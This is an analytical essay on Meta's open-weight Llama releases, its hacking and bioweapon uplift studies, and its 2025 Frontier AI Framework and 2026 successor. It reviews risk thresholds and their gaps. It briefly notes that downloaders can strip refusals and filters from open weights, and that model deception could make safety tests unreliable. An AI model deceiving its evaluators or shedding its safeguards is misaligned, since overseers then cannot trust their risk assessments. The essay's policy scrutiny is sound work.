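The promise is hard for Meta to keep. If somebody finds a way to fine-tune a model past a threshold six months after its release, Meta cannot correct or recall the copies that people already have. It therefore has to judge the risk correctly before release, including the risk from whatever strangers might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards. Such changes are surely part of the "foreseeable" misuse in commitment I, since Zuckerberg had foreseen them in April.

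### The essay and Llama 3.1

Meta's next big release was Llama 3.1, on 23 July 2024. The largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that open source would give more people the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and help people deploy the technology more evenly and safely.

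Meta also had business reasons for releasing open models. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Google, Microsoft and Amazon own cloud-computing services and Meta does not, so Meta gains from open models that other companies' clouds can host. In April, Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta would save billions of dollars if outsiders found ways to run the models 10% more cheaply. He also said he did not want rivals deciding what Meta could build, as Apple does on phones. He added that the calculation would be harder if the model itself became the product. Meta could therefore one day close a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

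Llama 3.1 was much closer to the frontier than the first LLaMA. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that human judges rated the largest version about level with the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and that it won some comparisons and lost others against the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Manning's argument that LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models therefore applied less well to Llama 3.1.

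Before release, Meta ran two studies of uplift, or how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with existing tools such as web search. For the first, on hacking, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its staff, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 "novices" with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with only the internet, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted how many phases of each attack people completed and timed each phase.

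*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that novices completed 22% more phases of an attack with the model and took about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack.

Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. That is a fair reading, but a modest real benefit could also produce a 22% improvement, and they acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone worked without the model first, so some of the gain may have come from practice, but some volunteers may have done worse in the second hour because it overlapped with their meetings.

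The second study was about chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and chance of success.

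Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for either kind of weapon, and it judged the risk from release to be low. The design was careful, and the extra tools made it a tougher test than giving people only a chatbot. But Meta did not report how many teams took part or what they scored. It said it had calculated the sample size it needed but did not say how large an effect that sample could detect, so outsiders can't tell how much uplift the study might have missed.

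Neither account of the uplift studies mentions using a version of the model without safety training. Wan and colleagues did use such a version in a separate phishing test, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. This is the better choice for open weights, because a determined attacker will remove the refusals anyway. In another test, Llama 3 attempted a ransomware attack on its own and failed to exploit any weaknesses. Wan and colleagues warned that people who fine-tuned the model or gave it better tools might get further. As a safeguard, they recommended that companies hosting the model use a filter called Llama Guard 3, but someone running the model at home can leave the filter out.

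They often judged Llama 3's risks against those of other leading models and found them similar. Manning had defended the first LLaMA in the same way, and the approach is reasonable for a single release. But the Frontier Model Forum later warned that such comparisons can lead to "risk creep", in which each developer adds a little risk to a rising baseline. Any risk that open weights add to that baseline is permanent.

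The studies were the sort of assessment Meta had agreed to in commitment I, but the documents don't show that Meta did them in response to Seoul. Meta had already reported in 2023 that it tested Llama 2 for help with weapons. In explaining their choice of risks, Wan and colleagues cited the White House commitments and two government agencies, but not the Seoul commitments. Meta did not name a result in either study that would have made it withhold the weights, though it still had until February to set such thresholds.

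### The Berkeley conference

In September the British government announced a conference on 21 and 22 November for companies to work on their frameworks before the French summit (UK government, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, 2024). Britain's AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, organized it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. According to the institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), the organizers invited about 100 people and asked the signatories to present current or draft frameworks for criticism. The topics included who should set thresholds and whether thresholds should depend only on a model's capabilities.

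John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who attended, said the event was held at the University of California, Berkeley. In *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, McDermid (2024) wrote that it included presentations on the frameworks that "the major AI suppliers" were developing. He thought the frameworks relied too much on testing finished models and too little on designing them to be safe. Neither he nor the organizers named the companies that presented, so their public accounts don't show whether Meta presented a draft or even attended.

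## The framework of February 2025 and what it delivered

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Meta (2025) described the document in its newsroom as "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul. Google DeepMind revised its own framework the same week, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and xAI published theirs that month. In March, METR (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks.

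The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February was less favourable to safety rules than the Seoul summit had been. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Meta had already written its announcement with Washington in mind. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI* preserves, Meta called open-source AI "essential for cementing America's position as a leader" and said that focusing on cyber, chemical and biological threats would protect national security while promoting innovation.

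AGORA's copy of the framework by Meta (2025) is very probably the February text, though it leaves out most footnotes. Its label, "Version 1.1", suggests that there was an earlier version, but AGORA dates the copy 3 February, and Meta calls the document its "first iteration" in the introduction. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 framework in April 2026, lists only the initial version of 3 February 2025 and version 2.0.

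### From outcomes to thresholds

Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. It chose six "catastrophic outcomes". Three are about computers:

- an AI breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help
- an AI finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them
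- automated fraud and scams do widespread economic damage

The other three are about weapons:

- people with low or moderate skill get known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled groups get biological weapons equivalent to known high-impact ones
- highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities

An outcome had to meet four conditions to get onto this list. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm had to be large, devastating and potentially irreversible. It had to be "net new", meaning that it could not already be produced with existing tools on that scale, at that cost or by those actors. The damage also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

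Meta then wrote eight threat scenarios, at least one for each outcome. In one, a small group without much skill reliably carries out complex laboratory procedures. Each scenario comes with examples of "enabling capabilities". For the laboratory scenario, these include setting out a complete procedure for a difficult biological experiment and interpreting the resulting images or data.

Under the framework, Meta first tests an early version of a model for these capabilities. If the model is not good enough at them, Meta continues to train and monitor it. If it is good enough, Meta runs further tests to see whether somebody could use the model to carry out the scenario, and may run uplift studies like the ones it did for Llama 3. The testers are supposed to give the model the tools an attacker might add, and they may allow for obstacles outside the model, such as the cost of computing or the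 difficulty of getting into a laboratory. Meta usually repeats the tests as training ends. A leadership team then reviews the risk that remains after safeguards and either approves the release or asks for more work.

The results place the model at one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Releases it |
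| High | Gives significant uplift, but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development and limits access to a small number of experts |

"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test. Meta explains in the appendix that a model meets it if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model that makes an attack much easier does not meet the test if the attackers could have succeeded without it, but it may still count as high risk, because that threshold depends on uplift.

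The thresholds for high and critical risk leave a gap. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a small group through making a weapon. Read literally, the definition of critical excludes both models because neither is unique, and the definition of high excludes them because each enables the scenario. They may not meet the uplift test either, because Meta defines uplift against existing resources, including "existing AI models". If the first model is already on the market, the second may add little and be rated moderate. Much would depend on how Meta made the comparison. A rival's closed model that refuses to discuss weapons gives an attacker little help, so an open-weight model without such refusals could still provide a large uplift.

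### How a critical model can become a high one

Meta treats each threat scenario as one essential step toward a catastrophe, so an attacker who completes it may still face other obstacles. When a model seems to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for those obstacles. If it finds one, it writes a new threat scenario about overcoming that obstacle, adds the scenario to the framework and tests the model again. The model's risk level can then drop to high.

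For example, a model might give a small group all the laboratory skill it needs to make a weapon, while the group still has no way of getting the starting material. Meta could add a scenario about acquiring the material and find that the model doesn't help with it. Meta can therefore rewrite its rules while it is still assessing a finished or half-finished model, which looks like changing the test to get the result it wants. The change lets Meta continue developing the model, but Meta still can't release a model rated high risk without further safeguards. If Meta finds no other obstacle to making the weapon, development stays stopped until it has adequate safeguards.

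### The LLaMA of 2023 under these rules

Meta wrote the framework two years after the first LLaMA, so it never assessed that model under these rules. The assessment that follows is hypothetical, but it shows fairly well what the rules cover.

LLaMA trailed the leading models, so it probably would not have counted as frontier AI. The framework's section on scope covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the definition in the appendix covers only those that "exceed" them. The difference is unimportant for LLaMA, but it could matter a great deal for a model close to the frontier, such as Llama 3.1. Meta would have had a good reason to include that model under the broader wording but could have left it out under the narrower one. When Meta changed the definition in 2026, it quoted the narrower wording as the old one.

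If Meta had applied the rules to LLaMA anyway, it would almost certainly have rated the model moderate, and the rule for a moderate model is to release it. The capabilities on Meta's list include solving hacking challenges at a professional level, doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant science, and carrying out long tasks with software tools. Nobody published tests of the first LLaMA for these capabilities, but Meta's studies of the much stronger Llama 3 had found no significant uplift.

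The senators had worried most about fraud, and large-scale fraud is on Meta's list. The scenario is a fully automated scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals now pay for such services. LLaMA could write the senators' example, a note from somebody's supposed son asking for money, but that is one small step in such a scam. The framework covers malware and phishing only as parts of an attack such as a break-in at a well-defended company. Answers about self-harm, antisemitic text and most harassment fall outside it. Meta notes that it assesses other risks elsewhere, but the framework would not have stopped a release because of them.

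The framework would not have dealt with the leak itself either. In its terms, the gated release of February 2023 was a "limited release" to trusted outside partners. Meta tests a model with its planned form of release in mind, and for a moderate-risk model it promises only that security will "depend on the release strategy". The framework does not require Meta to assume that a limited release will become a public one, although the senators thought Meta should have known that LLaMA's would. Meta may not release a high-risk model to any outsiders, so it could not send one to approved researchers. But the framework remains weak where Meta judges a model to be moderate-risk only because a few trusted people will have it, since that judgement would no longer hold if the model leaked.

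### Against the promises and the senators' question

Meta met the Seoul deadline, and the framework contains something on each of the main points. How much it delivered varies.

Meta had promised in commitment II to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them and give examples, and the framework does this with three thresholds, four conditions and eight scenarios. The Seoul text also requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Meta fell short of this. The framework names no test score or size of uplift that would make a model high risk. Meta also withheld the scenarios' detailed steps and the full lists of capabilities because it wanted to think more about how to balance openness and security. Meta's own experts can still judge a model's risk, but an outsider who disagrees has little to check their judgement against.

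In Commitment IV, Meta promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring its risks below the thresholds. Meta fulfilled this commitment most clearly, by writing "stop development" and "do not release" into the framework. It promises to protect a critical model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but that limit does not apply to the promise to stop. The words "in the proposed deployment context" are a more serious weakness. If Meta decided to offer a closely filtered service instead of publishing the weights, the risk might become manageable and the model would no longer be critical. That could be sensible, since a filtered service is safer, but it means Meta should rarely have to stop developing a model.

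For commitment VII, which covers telling the public how it carries out the other commitments, Meta said it would keep publishing model cards, research papers and developer guides, but it did not promise to announce which threshold each model had reached or why. For commitment VIII, Meta described the role of outsiders in loose terms. External experts join its workshops "where relevant" and its adversarial testing "when appropriate", while senior people inside the company make the final decision. Nobody outside Meta checks whether it follows the framework. Meta also argued that open weights let the wider community check a model's capabilities independently. This is an advantage over closed models, but most of that checking comes too late to affect the release decision.

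In question 6, the senators had asked whether Meta had guidelines for when a model should not be available to the public. Twenty months later, Meta had published some. Of the two approaches the senators had suggested, it chose the better one, basing the guidelines on what a model lets people do and not on its parameter count. The senators would probably have liked the form of the guidelines more than their scope, because most of the harms they had described are too small or too familiar to count as catastrophic and net new under the framework.

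### Objections and Meta's reasons

The cyber thresholds are high. One scenario requires an AI to defeat a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection on its own. Another involves finding flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more. Many real victims are much easier targets, and a model that could automatically break into thousands of badly protected clinics or small firms might never meet either description. Meta set the thresholds this high because it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes and not spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". It also wanted to avoid holding back useful models merely because somebody could abuse one of their abilities. Both aims are reasonable, but attacks on poorly defended targets are hardly theoretical. In the 2026 version, Meta changed the first scenario to a network with security "typical for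 that class of environment", provided the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

The framework covers safeguards only briefly. Meta lists fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, screening for sanctions and location, and releasing a model in stages. It says the right mix depends on the model and the release plan, and refers readers to its Llama papers for details. These measures could work well for a model that stays on Meta's machines, but they do much less for open weights, because people who download the weights can remove them. If Meta takes its own rules seriously, it will seldom be able to lower a model's risk from high to moderate and still publish the weights.

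The Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted binding safety rules, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", and noted that Meta had already promised such thresholds in Seoul. Its main complaint was that the framework covers only misuse by people, although experts expected AI agents, which act with some independence, to be a major trend that year. Meta does mention that deception could make its tests unreliable and that automated AI research could make a model more capable after release, but it treats neither as a catastrophic outcome in its own right. Part of the reason is probably that Meta requires itself to be able to trace and simulate a path to the disaster, which is much harder for an AI escaping human control than for a break-in. This requirement keeps the rules practical but leaves out the dangers that people understand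 least.

The group also found "uniquely" ambiguous. It asked whether a model would count if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same job, which the appendix only partly resolves. The group also objected that a model must have all the enabling capabilities before Meta acts, but this slightly overstates the requirement. Meta looks for all of them before asking whether a model uniquely enables a scenario, but a model can reach the high threshold, and stay unreleased, by giving significant uplift on key tasks.

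The decision then depends on what "significant uplift" means. In a footnote, Meta concedes that the science of evaluation is "not sufficiently robust" to give definitive numbers for uplift. It therefore leaves the judgement to experts, including outsiders where appropriate, and the final approval to senior decision-makers. In Meta's 2024 hacking study, for example, the novices' gain with Llama 3 was not statistically significant, and the framework does not settle whether a result like that is reassuring or too uncertain to use. The senior decision-makers also work for a company that has paid for the model and wants to release it.

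The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety. The panel gave Meta an F in December 2024, the lowest grade among six companies, and a D in July 2025, five months after the framework came out. The grades cover much more than frameworks, so publishing the framework can explain only part of this modest improvement.

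### The second version

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) presented it together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a new model whose weights Meta kept closed. The new version covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI. It also replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main test, which should put more models at the upper thresholds. The stated consequences of reaching them are milder, because "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" and "stop" became "develop with mitigations". This is partly a change of wording, since the 2025 rules also let Meta proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Meta applied the new rule in July, when it found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high threshold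 before safeguards were applied and released it with them (Meta, 2026). On 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon" and to let the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, the same day, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). By 2 September, Meta still planned to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
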